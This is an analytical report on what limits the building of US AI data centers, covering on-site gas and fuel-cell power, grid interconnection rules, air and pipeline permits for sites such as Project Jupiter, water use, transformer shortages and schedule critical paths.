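Batteries store electricity but do not generate it, so a site that uses them still needs another power source. They can smooth out sudden changes in the site's demand, supply power for the seconds before backup generators start, or replace grid power for a few hours at peak times.

Developers with money can move ahead of others in these equipment queues. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a prepayment of 10 to 15 percent is now standard for reserving on-site generation.

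Data centers with on-site power cost much more to build than those that rely on the grid. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview puts a typical powered shell, meaning a finished data center without its chips, at $9 to 11 billion per gigawatt. This comparison relies on one company's figure, and the two costs aren't fully comparable. Grid customers pay for power plants gradually through their electricity bills, while Crusoe pays for its own at the start and still has to buy gas afterwards.

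Even a premium of about $9 billion per gigawatt for on-site power can be worth paying. If the $26 billion of servers and networks in each gigawatt are to earn back their cost over five years, they must bring in about $5.2 billion a year after running costs. By that rough measure, the premium pays for itself if on-site power opens the site about 21 months earlier. A developer facing a seven-year wait for the grid should easily save that much time, but one that could connect in two years almost certainly would not.

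Reliable power is harder to get. The Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information, cited by Cleanview. The cooling faults might have happened with grid power as well, but a site that depends on its own generators also needs either more capacity than it uses or the grid as a backup. If each of 29 turbines were out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 29 would be working at once only 23 percent of the time (0.95²⁹). With 670 small engines, a single failure would hardly matter, but mechanics would nearly always be repairing some of them.

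On-site power has not clearly been faster either. Cleanview finds that the first data center to reach one gigawatt, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, used grid power rather than on-site jet engines. When it passed one gigawatt in March 2026, it had about five times as much capacity as Abilene, although construction had begun at around the same time.

That is true of these two sites, but a developer without a grid connection should not necessarily wait for one. New Carlisle got its power quickly, which is not possible at many locations. The gas-powered Colossus 2 had reached nearly the same size by mid-2026. The three sites suggest that on-site power can work at a gigawatt but is a poor substitute for a grid connection that is available soon.

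### Agreeing to use less at peak times

Utilities build for the few hours each year when demand is highest, so much of the grid has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its consumption in those hours may be able to connect before the utility finishes grid upgrades. In PJM, a large site that wants full service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade, while interruptible service would let it start sooner, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026) also expects developers that are prepared to cut their load to get power first.

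*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much constant new demand the 22 largest US grid areas could serve without exceeding the peaks operators already plan for. The estimate is 76 gigawatts if the new users give up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly consumption, 98 gigawatts at 0.5 percent, and 126 gigawatts at 1 percent.

A 0.25 percent cut is equivalent to 22 hours a year at zero power, though a site would spread it over more hours by cutting only part of its load. Over seven years it adds up to about six days of lost computing. A developer that got even one extra year of operation in return would gain far more computing than it lost.

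The Duke estimates measure spare generating capacity across whole regions. They do not establish that the lines to a particular site can carry the load, and a site on a congested line might face cuts far more often. Sites also need a way to make the cuts, such as pausing training runs, moving users' requests to another region, starting backup generators or using batteries. A one-gigawatt site would need two gigawatt-hours of battery storage to cover a two-hour cut completely.

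SPP already has a service of this kind, which FERC approved in June 2026. Large sites can use whatever transmission capacity is available, subject to interruption, while they arrange a permanent supply. Each site can use the service for up to seven years, a limit meant to stop sites from relying on it indefinitely. SPP does not guarantee that interruptions will stay as low as 0.25 percent, which may worry a developer's lenders more than its engineers.

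### The rules in late 2026

Federal rules for connecting large users are changing, but too late to affect most sites due before 2028. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. It wanted clearer applications and studies, protection from data centers' costs for other customers, services for flexible users, and better arrangements for sites that share a location with a power plant. FERC suggested treating any new site with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a high-voltage connection as a large load.

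FERC's six "show cause" orders on large load interconnection did not themselves change any grid operator's rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Major operators filed their proposals on November 16. Some focused on flexible demand, upgrade costs, or rules for users that bring their own generation (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

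PJM (2026) goes further, proposing a "Fast Energization" process that would study new power plants and large users together and finish in one year. It would also require money and proof of readiness earlier, to drive out speculative projects. Large corporate energy buyers object. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for their association, argues that the combined queue would slow both new generation and new connections. A combined study could avoid duplicated work, but it could also make a data center's result depend on power plants whose developers later withdraw.

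PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC agrees on time, the first one-year study would be very unlikely to finish before spring 2028, and construction of any upgrades would follow.

PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

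Data centers that share a site with a power plant have clearer terms for grid service. They can choose an interim service while upgrades continue, a firm service for a contracted amount of grid power, or a cheaper interruptible service. FERC set rates and conditions for these services in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

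PJM is also trying to increase supply. It has a fast-track review for up to ten power plants a year over two years, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would supply 5 gigawatts, less than the shortfall in the 2027/28 auction. PJM hopes to begin its separate purchase of extra capacity on March 1, 2027, and to charge the cost to the large users that make it necessary (PJM, 2026).

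Texas has tried to clear its queue with Senate Bill 6, which requires large users to prove that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept terms under which the grid operator, ERCOT, can cut their power. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed as a result, although ERCOT still had more than 410 gigawatts to assess in April 2026. The fee alone is unlikely to discourage many developers, since a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion. Requiring proof of site control probably discourages more of them, because it makes it harder to file for land they have no right to use.

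### Whether power limits AI or only makes it dearer

The first reason to think power limits US growth is that the electricity industry builds slowly. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry had fallen out of practice after 25 years of little growth in demand. NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, expects summer peak demand to rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, an increase 69 percent larger than it had projected a year earlier. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers want.

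Burke's prediction may well come true without much effect on the national total. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, so plans to finish in one or two years were often unrealistic from the start.

They also argue that power has barely affected the total for 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts based on satellite images and local filings. In the six months to June 2026, the firm changed its forecast of how much capacity the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented sites by less than 5 percent. They say most of the canceled projects never had land, power or equipment, and experienced developers find ways around a slow grid. Meta, for example, is paying the utility Entergy to build and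 run power plants for it, and Oracle is supplying batteries to the Michigan utility DTE.

A stable forecast is good evidence against a sudden wave of power-related delays in 2026, but weaker evidence that power is not a limit at all. If SemiAnalysis had already allowed for slow grid connections, its forecast would hold steady even if a shortage of electricity were keeping developers from building much more.

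Higher costs can also reduce how much gets built. Adding $9 billion to the roughly $38 billion cost of a gigawatt raises the price by about a quarter, so a fixed budget buys about a fifth less capacity. If that premium applied to every new site, the loss would equal about three months of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year. This would be a one-time delay that left the growth rate unchanged, provided that the premium did not keep rising.

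It is unclear whether developers can keep adding power outside the grid as fast as AI grows. They have so far responded to each shortage by switching to a more expensive technology, first from combined-cycle plants to aeroderivative turbines and then to engines and fuel cells. But the power plants now on order are far larger than any their designers have run before, and equipment factories can take two to three years to expand. In 2026, power shortages seem to have made AI data centers more expensive and delayed some, without reducing the national total by much. A lasting slowdown is a real possibility from 2028 onward, and rising lead times for engines and fuel cells would be an early sign of it.

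| Route | Typical wait | Signs that it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid connection | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia; 7 to 10 in several metropolitan areas | No signed agreement; network upgrades not under way |
| Interruptible grid connection | Shorter than for full service, but with little record so far | No batteries or other means of cutting load; no plan for permanent service |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | Up to 7 years | No reserved place in the manufacturer's queue |
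| Aeroderivative turbines | Several years by spring 2026 | Turbine model still undecided; no spare units; no air permit |
| Reciprocating engines | Depends on places in the manufacturer's queue | No air permit; a developer new to running a power plant |
| Fuel cells | 90 days promised for one data center; unproven at gigawatt scale | No gas pipeline |
| Batteries | Depends on the main power source | Developer counts them as generation |

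## Permits, local opposition and water

A developer that generates its own electricity avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it needs many of the same permits as a power station. It needs an air pollution permit and, unless the site already has a large gas supply, someone must also get a permit for a pipeline. Officials, courts and neighbors can delay either permit until long after the buildings are finished.

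### The approvals a large site needs

The first approval usually comes from a city or county, which decides, normally after public hearings, whether farmland or scrubland can become an industrial site. It often negotiates over noise, taxes and water at the same time. Most of the other approvals depend on where the site gets its power and how it cools its chips. The times below are rough, and several approvals can proceed at once.

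| Approval | Who grants it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | A few months to a year; longer if residents sue |
| Air permit, minor source | State or local air agency | In New Mexico, about 3 months from a complete application, or 6 with a public hearing |
| Air permit, major source | State or local air agency, or the federal Environmental Protection Agency | Up to a year from a complete application by law; often longer in practice |
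| Water supply and discharge | Local utility and state agencies; the Army Corps of Engineers where building would fill wetlands | Weeks if the utility has spare capacity; a year or more for a new water right or a large wetland permit |
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC, plus the owners of land on the route | About a year for a full review, then construction |
| Federal environmental review | Whichever federal agency has to approve part of the project | Legal limit of one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement |

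Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency must approve, fund or lease something. A data center on private land with grid power may never need a review, but a new branch of an interstate gas pipeline triggers one. FERC had started its review of two large pipelines in the Southeast by September 2025 and finished in June 2026 (Marcellus Drilling News, *FERC Issues Positive Final EIS for 2 Kinder Southeast Pipe Projects*, 2026). Construction can take longer than the review. FERC approved a 111-mile pipeline across Mississippi in September 2026, and its owner expects to deliver gas in April 2028 at the earliest (Marcellus Drilling News, *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast*, 2026). Pipelines that stay within Texas do not need FERC's certificate, which probably helps explain why so many gas-powered sites are there.

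### The 250-ton threshold

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site in an area with acceptable air quality generally counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The threshold is 100 tons for some kinds of plant, including combined-cycle plants. For gas turbines, the most important pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

A major source has to install the best available pollution controls, model its effect on the surrounding air and go through a longer public process. A minor source avoids most of that. Regulators classify a source by what its equipment could emit if it ran at full power all year, unless the permit sets a lower, enforceable limit. Developers therefore ask for a limit just under 250 tons.

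A gigawatt of generation running all year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours. To keep within 250 tons, or 500,000 pounds, it can emit only

500,000 ÷ 8,760,000 ≈ 0.057 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour.

Small gas turbines with good catalysts emit very roughly 0.09 pounds per megawatt-hour, so a gigawatt of them running all year would produce nearly 400 tons. A developer can run the turbines less, buy cleaner equipment, or divide the plant and apply for two permits. Dividing it is risky because regulators normally combine the emissions of neighboring plants in the same industry with the same owner.

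### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, Oracle's Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has had trouble with its air permit and its pipeline. STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the site, and Oracle will run it for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that the site's four buildings will have 2.2 gigawatts of facility power and compute equal to 4.6 million H100s, 2.7 times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

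The developers first planned two separate gas-fired plants, East and West, and applied for an air permit for each in November 2025. They asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state reviewers calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and thought the limits were too close to the threshold for a major source to be enforceable. The two limits add up to about 499 tons, so if the state had counted the plants as one, the site would have been a major source even if both plants had stayed within their limits.

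Project Jupiter's air permits drew about 7,155 public comments. In March, New Mexico's environment secretary approved a public hearing (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*), and the target date for a decision moved from April 22 to July 21.

In late April the developers replaced both applications with one for fuel cells, which would also replace the planned diesel generators, as Oracle (2026) announced. The new application forecast about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far below the threshold. But it restarted the review, and the new deadline for a decision was November 23, seven months after the original target.

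Fuel cells that run on gas still emit carbon dioxide. D'Ammassa (2026) put Project Jupiter's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's, in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*. Under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, greenhouse gases alone cannot make a site a major source, but they have given opponents a strong argument.

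In October the local press published emails in which state staff noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in newer modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). In *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, Oracle then proposed a design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent. The change may make approval more likely, but it gave the state more to check in the weeks before the public hearing. The completed buildings still had no power on November 5, when Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the state and the developers had both asked for a later hearing.

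The pipeline has been harder to settle. The fuel cells need up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day from a new 17-mile line called Green Chile. Its builder, Transwestern, signed a contract in September 2025 to have it running by August 15, 2026. In January 2026, the company asked FERC for expedited approval, which is meant for routine projects. In March, the State Land Office refused to let the line cross state land. In April, FERC staff objected that the project lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the deadline to resolve the objection, and on May 15 FERC began a full review that required the company to study routes avoiding state land. Transwestern replied that no such route was workable.

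The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again in July. She objected to the project's emissions and its burden on the state's water, and saw no significant benefit for state lands (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October the state's attorney general called FERC's environmental review inadequate (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

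Her refusals may delay the pipeline without stopping it. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a company with a full FERC certificate can take state-owned land for a pipeline if it pays for the land. Transwestern could therefore use the slower federal review to get the land without the state's consent.

Opponents have also used the pipeline's lack of approval to hold up the air permit. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, argued that the air permit hearing was premature while the pipeline lacked approval, and the state's Supreme Court paused the hearing in August (KANW, 2026). The court let the process resume in mid-September, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

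Published dates for the site are up to two years apart, partly because they refer to different events.

| Who gave the date | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Whole site complete | End of 2028 |
| Oracle | June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Transwestern | August 2026 | Pipeline in service | February 1, 2027 |

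Epoch AI made its projection before the developers gave up on turbines and before FERC began its full review, so the projected date is probably too early. Oracle still described the project as on schedule after the second refusal in July (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*). For that to be true, Transwestern would have to get its certificate, acquire the land and lay the pipe within a few months.

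The 2029 date seems too late if the remaining reviews go normally. If FERC approves the pipeline in spring 2027 and construction takes nine months, gas would arrive around the start of 2028, and some of the fuel cells could be running later that year. A successful lawsuit against either approval would make 2029 much more likely.

Even a long delay here would barely affect the world's total compute, though it would be far more serious for OpenAI. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, it will reach about 130 million at the end of 2027. The whole site would be 3.5 percent of that, or about two weeks of growth. Oracle could also install some of the chips elsewhere.

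### Turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, moved much faster by running turbines without air permits. Opponents counted as many as 35 running at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site. The company argued that temporary equipment did not need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced in June 2025 that it would sue. In July, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

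Mississippi regulators also let the company start its Colossus 2 turbines in Southaven under an exemption for temporary equipment. The NAACP gave notice of a second lawsuit in February 2026, and a month later the state's permit board approved 41 turbines.

By then the site had been running for about five months, so legal action came too late to delay its opening. Epoch AI's satellite record shows workers clearing land in February 2025 and the first 239 megawatts of IT power in operation by October. A court could still order fines or better pollution controls, and an order to shut down turbines would reduce the site's computing capacity.

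Project Jupiter's developers applied for permits in November 2025 and still had no power a year later. The comparison somewhat favors xAI, which started with an existing building in an industrial area and did not have to wait for a new interstate pipeline. xAI's method also depends on regulators accepting that a large power plant can be temporary. Where they do, the formal length of a permit process does not reliably predict when a site will open.

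### Federal efforts to speed things up

The federal government wants faster approvals. An executive order in July 2025 told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to make federal land available for them. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argues that gas projects without major effects on pipeline operations or customers should not face unnecessary scrutiny (Law360, *FERC Chair Maintains Push To Fast-Track Gas Pipeline Work*). On one day in July 2026, FERC approved about 500 miles of pipeline worth $5.2 billion (Marcellus Drilling News, *FERC Green-Lights $5.2B Kinder Morgan Southeast Gas Push*, 2026).

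Congress is also considering a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) examines whether the bill would help the largest data centers, using Project Jupiter as an example. A quicker federal certificate would let Transwestern take the state land sooner. But New Mexico's staff decide on the air permit, and the state's historic preservation office helped derail the expedited approval. Federal reform would also leave zoning to cities and counties, where many projects fail.

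### Local opposition and the 2026 elections

Residents object to noise, pollution, water use, higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland. They also distrust developers whose plans keep changing. In an Oracle blog post to local residents, *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, Robin (2026) acknowledges that people were asking how they could believe anything the company said after its story had changed.

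Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow* that Sightline Climate attributes expected delays partly to community opposition, along with power and equipment shortages. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that developers had withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary freeze on new construction permits. At least four counties in Indiana had adopted one. Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have created the first statewide ban.

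Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that these measures mostly cover places with little development. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned, and the four Indiana counties had no data centers, only early proposals. Indiana has 92 counties, so a developer shut out of four can usually find land in another. They also argue that opposition often stops speculative proposals but rarely slows a well-financed project already under way, with Project Jupiter as one of the exceptions.

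That is convincing for capacity due in 2026, but much less so for later years. Large sites take years to build, so a moratorium passed in 2026 would mostly block those due around 2030, and the forecast for 2026 could stay stable even if the moratorium reduced later capacity. Places with few data centers may also have been the first to pass moratoriums because they had the least to lose.

Opposition has also reached more important places. Compass, a large developer, withdrew from a project in Prince William County, in Northern Virginia. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites have met serious resistance. Besides New Mexico, Epoch AI lists local opposition in Saline Township, Michigan, where developers plan 1.4 gigawatts, and a ban on data centers in Lordstown, Ohio. Building had begun in Michigan anyway, and the Lordstown ban applies only to future projects.

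The November 2026 elections may have put more data center projects at risk. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faces new risk as a result, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). Texas, Ohio and Georgia are the most exposed. Developers are building heavily in all three, so new restrictions there would matter far more than those in Maine or rural Indiana.

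The capacity lost would probably be much less than 191 gigawatts. Requests from large users across the US exceed a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), but most of that is phantom demand. If only one gigawatt in eight is real, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply for data center requests in Texas, about 25 gigawatts of serious projects would be at risk, spread over several years. Orennia may already have removed some speculative projects, in which case the number is higher.

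Developers had not visibly pulled back by late 2026. Industrial Info Resources' *FERC Approves Six Natural Gas Projects in Six States* includes a notice that the firm is tracking $160 billion of US data center projects due to start construction in the fourth quarter, despite efforts to pause or ban such work. At Epoch AI's cost estimates, $160 billion would pay for about 4 gigawatts of IT power including servers, or 13 gigawatts without them. Planned starts often slip, and these projects were approved before the elections. A fall in new zoning approvals in Texas, Ohio or Georgia during 2027 would be a better early sign of trouble.

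### How much water a site uses

In evaporative cooling, water carries heat from the building to outdoor towers, where some of it evaporates and takes the heat away. The operator has to replace that water. In a closed-loop system with dry cooling, the same liquid circulates between the chips and outdoor radiators with large fans, and none evaporates. Developers sometimes also call a system "closed-loop" when a sealed loop inside the building passes its heat to evaporative towers outside. At least six of the seven Stargate sites use systems that do not evaporate water, according to Epoch AI.

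Physics gives a good estimate of what an evaporative system needs. Suppose a site with one gigawatt of IT power runs at 70 percent of capacity on average. Evaporating a kilogram of water, which is about a liter, removes 2.4 million joules of heat. Over a year, the site evaporates

0.7 × 10⁹ watts × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ÷ 2.4 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram ≈ 9.2 × 10⁹ kilograms,

or about 9.2 billion liters (2.4 billion gallons). Operators also have to flush the towers to stop minerals from building up, which might add a third. The total is around 12 billion liters a year, as much as 30,000 American households use at home. In a cool climate the site would need less, since outside air can do some of the work.

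A dry-cooled site needs very little water after its cooling system is first filled. Even if its pipes and tanks held 40 million liters, a generous assumption, and the operator replaced all of it every year, the site would use less than 0.5% as much water as the evaporative site. Toilets and kitchens would add a few million liters a year.

Dry cooling uses more electricity, especially on hot days, when fans and chillers work hardest. For the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI estimated that 1.4 gigawatts of IT power would need about 2 gigawatts of facility power, because of the hot summers and closed-loop cooling. That is 1.43 times the IT power, compared with the 1.2 times that Epoch AI uses for the big cloud companies, a difference of 230 megawatts for each gigawatt of IT power. Not all of the difference is due to cooling, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the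 extra power for dry cooling.

At 70 percent use and an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost at most $85 million a year. That is under 2 percent of the $5.2 billion a year that the servers and networks in a one-gigawatt site have to earn. If gas plants with their own cooling towers supplied the extra electricity, they might evaporate about a billion liters of water, which would offset a ninth of the water saving.

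Dry cooling is a greater disadvantage where power is scarce. With 2 gigawatts of facility power, a site could run 1.67 gigawatts of computing hardware at the lower multiplier but only 1.4 at the higher one, so dry cooling could reduce the site's computing capacity by up to 16 percent. If every new site made the same switch, the one-time loss would equal about two months of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Forecasts that use the higher multiplier already include this loss.

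### Whether water stops projects

Water has stopped or delayed data centers, usually because people objected to its use rather than because there wasn't enough. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large proposed campus, after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer had planned to rely mainly on reclaimed wastewater, but it then switched to a closed-loop, air-cooled design that could do without that water and pursued the project outside the city.

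Garcia Richard's objection in New Mexico is similar. She cited the burden on the state's water, even though the site has closed-loop cooling and Oracle chose fuel cells partly to use less water. She also cited emissions and the lack of benefit to state lands, so a design that used no water might not have changed her mind.

Water supply mattered more in Chile, where the Santiago region had been in drought for more than a decade. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google data center in Santiago and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer the facility would draw on. Google decided to use air cooling instead, which removed most of the project's demand for water but required it to restart the permit process.

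## Finding the step that sets the opening date

Project Jupiter needs a gas pipeline and an air permit before it can run. If either arrives after the buildings are ready, finishing the buildings faster would not have opened the site sooner. Planners call the chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date its critical path. A delay changes the opening date only if it affects a step on that path, or is long enough to put the delayed step on it.

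### A worked schedule

Take an invented site whose developer already owns the land and begins everything else in month 0. Four chains of work run in parallel:

- **Power:** grid studies and an agreement take 12 months, and the utility then needs 18 to build new lines. Power is ready in month 30.
- **Transformers:** engineers take 4 months to specify them, and the manufacturer delivers 30 months later, in month 34.
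- **Building:** permits take 9 months, construction up to the roof 12, and fitting out the power and cooling systems 3. The building is ready in month 24.
- **Chips:** the developer orders them in month 10 and receives them in month 22.

When all four are ready, crews need two more months to install the racks, connect the network and test the site. The opening date is therefore two months after the latest of the four dates, or month 36. If nothing else is late, the site starts operating five months after the roof is finished, which matches the 150 days Epoch AI assumes by default when it dates sites from satellite images.

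The table shows what happens when the developer speeds up one chain after another. Each of the last two rows includes the improvements from the row above it.

| Plan | Power | Transformers | Building | Chips | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 34 | 24 | 22 | Month 36 |
| Building six months faster | 30 | 34 | 18 | 22 | Month 36 |
| Transformers a year faster instead | 30 | 22 | 24 | 22 | Month 32 |
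| On-site power as well, ready in month 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 | Month 26 |
| Building three months faster as well | 20 | 22 | 21 | 22 | Month 24 |

In the original plan, finishing the building six months sooner doesn't change the opening date. Getting the transformers a year sooner moves the opening up by only four months, because the grid connection then becomes the slowest chain of steps. Once the developer switches to on-site power, the opening date depends on the building, so faster construction moves it up.

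In the original plan, the building could be ten months late and the chips twelve months late without delaying the opening. Planners call this spare time "float". An accurate report that the site's zoning permit was six months late would therefore not be evidence of a later opening.

Float also explains why sites tend to open late even when each part of the plan is reasonable. A chain that finishes early can't make up for one that finishes late, so all four must be ready by the planned date. If each has a 70 percent chance of being ready by then, and the chances are independent, the site has only a 24 percent chance of opening on time (0.7⁴).

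Developers have good reason to bring in the chips last, because servers lose value quickly and a year in storage wastes roughly a fifth of a five-year working life. If the chips arrive just as the hall is ready, that is a sign of good planning and does not by itself show that chips are scarce.

### Transformers and switchgear

A large site needs big transformers in its substation and many smaller ones near the halls. It also needs switchgear, the switches and breakers that route power and cut off faulty circuits. Generating power on site doesn't avoid the wait for transformers, since large generators usually need their own to raise the voltage of their output.

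In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for a power transformer, 143 for a generator transformer and 44 for switchgear, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. Other estimates range widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest, and reports that some suppliers' switchgear is effectively sold out through 2028.

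Much of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. The largest transformers take longest, and a new customer waits longer than one that reserved factory time years ago. Knowing whether a particular developer has already ordered is more useful to a forecaster than knowing the average wait.

Part of the wait for large transformers comes from bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry a conductor through the metal casing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers now quote lead times of three to five years for the bushings used with tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. A transformer factory therefore has a critical path too. If it doubled its assembly lines, it still could not ship more large transformers until it had more bushings.

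Transformer supply is growing, but slowly. Rystad Energy expects factories to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of manufacturing capacity in 2026 (one gigavolt-ampere is very roughly enough to carry a gigawatt through one change of voltage). But Hitachi Energy does not expect to open a Virginia plant it announced in September 2025 until 2028. Demand for generator transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in pv magazine.

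Knuhtsen and colleagues say equipment lead times have stabilized somewhat over the past year, although most critical items still take longer than a year. That is mildly reassuring. A lead time is roughly the order backlog divided by yearly output, so a stable lead time means output is growing about as fast as the backlog. Developers can also plan for a long but steady wait, so it delays only those that failed to do so.

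Experienced developers order transformers and switchgear while they are still deciding what to build, and pay in advance to hold a place in the factory's schedule. This gets their sites open sooner but doesn't increase the factory's output, so another customer, who may be a smaller developer or a utility, waits longer. Prepayment therefore changes which sites are late much more than how much capacity opens in total.

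Chinese manufacturers add to the total supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI, for example, probably uses transformers or breakers from Sieyuan, a Chinese company, and they report that some big cloud companies buy directly from Chinese suppliers. In April 2026 Bloomberg described this reliance on Chinese parts as a weakness in the US build-out. The imports shorten the wait for equipment now, but a new tariff or ban could lengthen it again for any developer whose order had not yet arrived.

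### Labor, prefabrication and commissioning

Fitting out a hall takes more skilled work than putting up its walls. Electricians connect the switchgear and backup power, and pipe fitters install the cooling loops. Construction executives say that sites have too few workers in both trades, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy deny that their projects are late.

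Both accounts could be true, because a developer can often solve a labor shortage by spending more. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies in Abilene paying inflated wages and housing workers on site. The evidence of a shortage is credible, but it comes mostly from executives who have to defend their schedules, and it doesn't show how many months of delay the shortage has caused.

Prefabrication reduces the need for skilled workers on site. A factory assembles a complete electrical room or cooling unit, and the site crew only has to put it in place and connect it. The factory can also do this work while the foundations go in, instead of afterward. But a prefabricated room still can't leave the factory until its last component arrives.

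Commissioning is the final round of testing before a site opens. Engineers start each machine, run the systems together, and then put the site under full load, often with banks of heaters in place of servers, while they simulate failures. Some faults appear only when everything runs at once. Because commissioning comes at the end of every chain of tasks, a month lost there delays the opening by a month.

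The cloud company Nebius's campus in New Jersey shows that a data center can open late even when its shell goes up very quickly. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months and reach 100 by the end of the year. Precast walls and prefabricated parts made the shell quick to build.

Late deliveries from a few suppliers first stretched the four months to six. Installing and testing the mechanical and electrical systems then took far longer than building the shell had. In September an executive said the 50-megawatt building was almost ready, but satellite images showed that cooling units for only half of it were being installed on the roof that month. About 25 megawatts opened in October. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the other 25 followed in January or February 2026, ten or eleven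 months after the start.

They also point out that ten or eleven months is very fast by industry standards. The site was late only because the target was unrealistic. In mid-December the campus was 75 megawatts short of its year-end target, which is only about 0.25 percent of the roughly 30 gigawatts that all AI chips sold worldwide by then would need, or a day's growth in compute.

In late 2024, Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that also hosts AI chips, expected to start delivering capacity to its customer CoreWeave by the middle of 2025, at Denton, Texas, and other sites. It later expanded the Denton project by 70 megawatts and aimed to have 250 megawatts ready for CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It reported permitting problems and then delays from weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed. On October 29, satellite images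 showed several buildings with no cooling units, so the company had no realistic chance of meeting the target.

Changes to Nvidia's GB200 servers also contributed to the delay by forcing Core Scientific to redesign parts of the site. The worked schedule leaves out this complication. Builders have to know which chips a hall will hold before they can finish its cooling and power systems, so a late change in the chip chain can delay the building chain even if the chips arrive on time.

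Cooling units are large and sit outdoors, so they are a good way to check fit-out progress from outside the building. Epoch AI postpones its estimated opening date if a site still lacks cooling or power equipment 150 days after the roof is finished. A developer's announcement that a building is complete is much weaker evidence, as the New Jersey case shows.

### Whether sites or chips are scarcer

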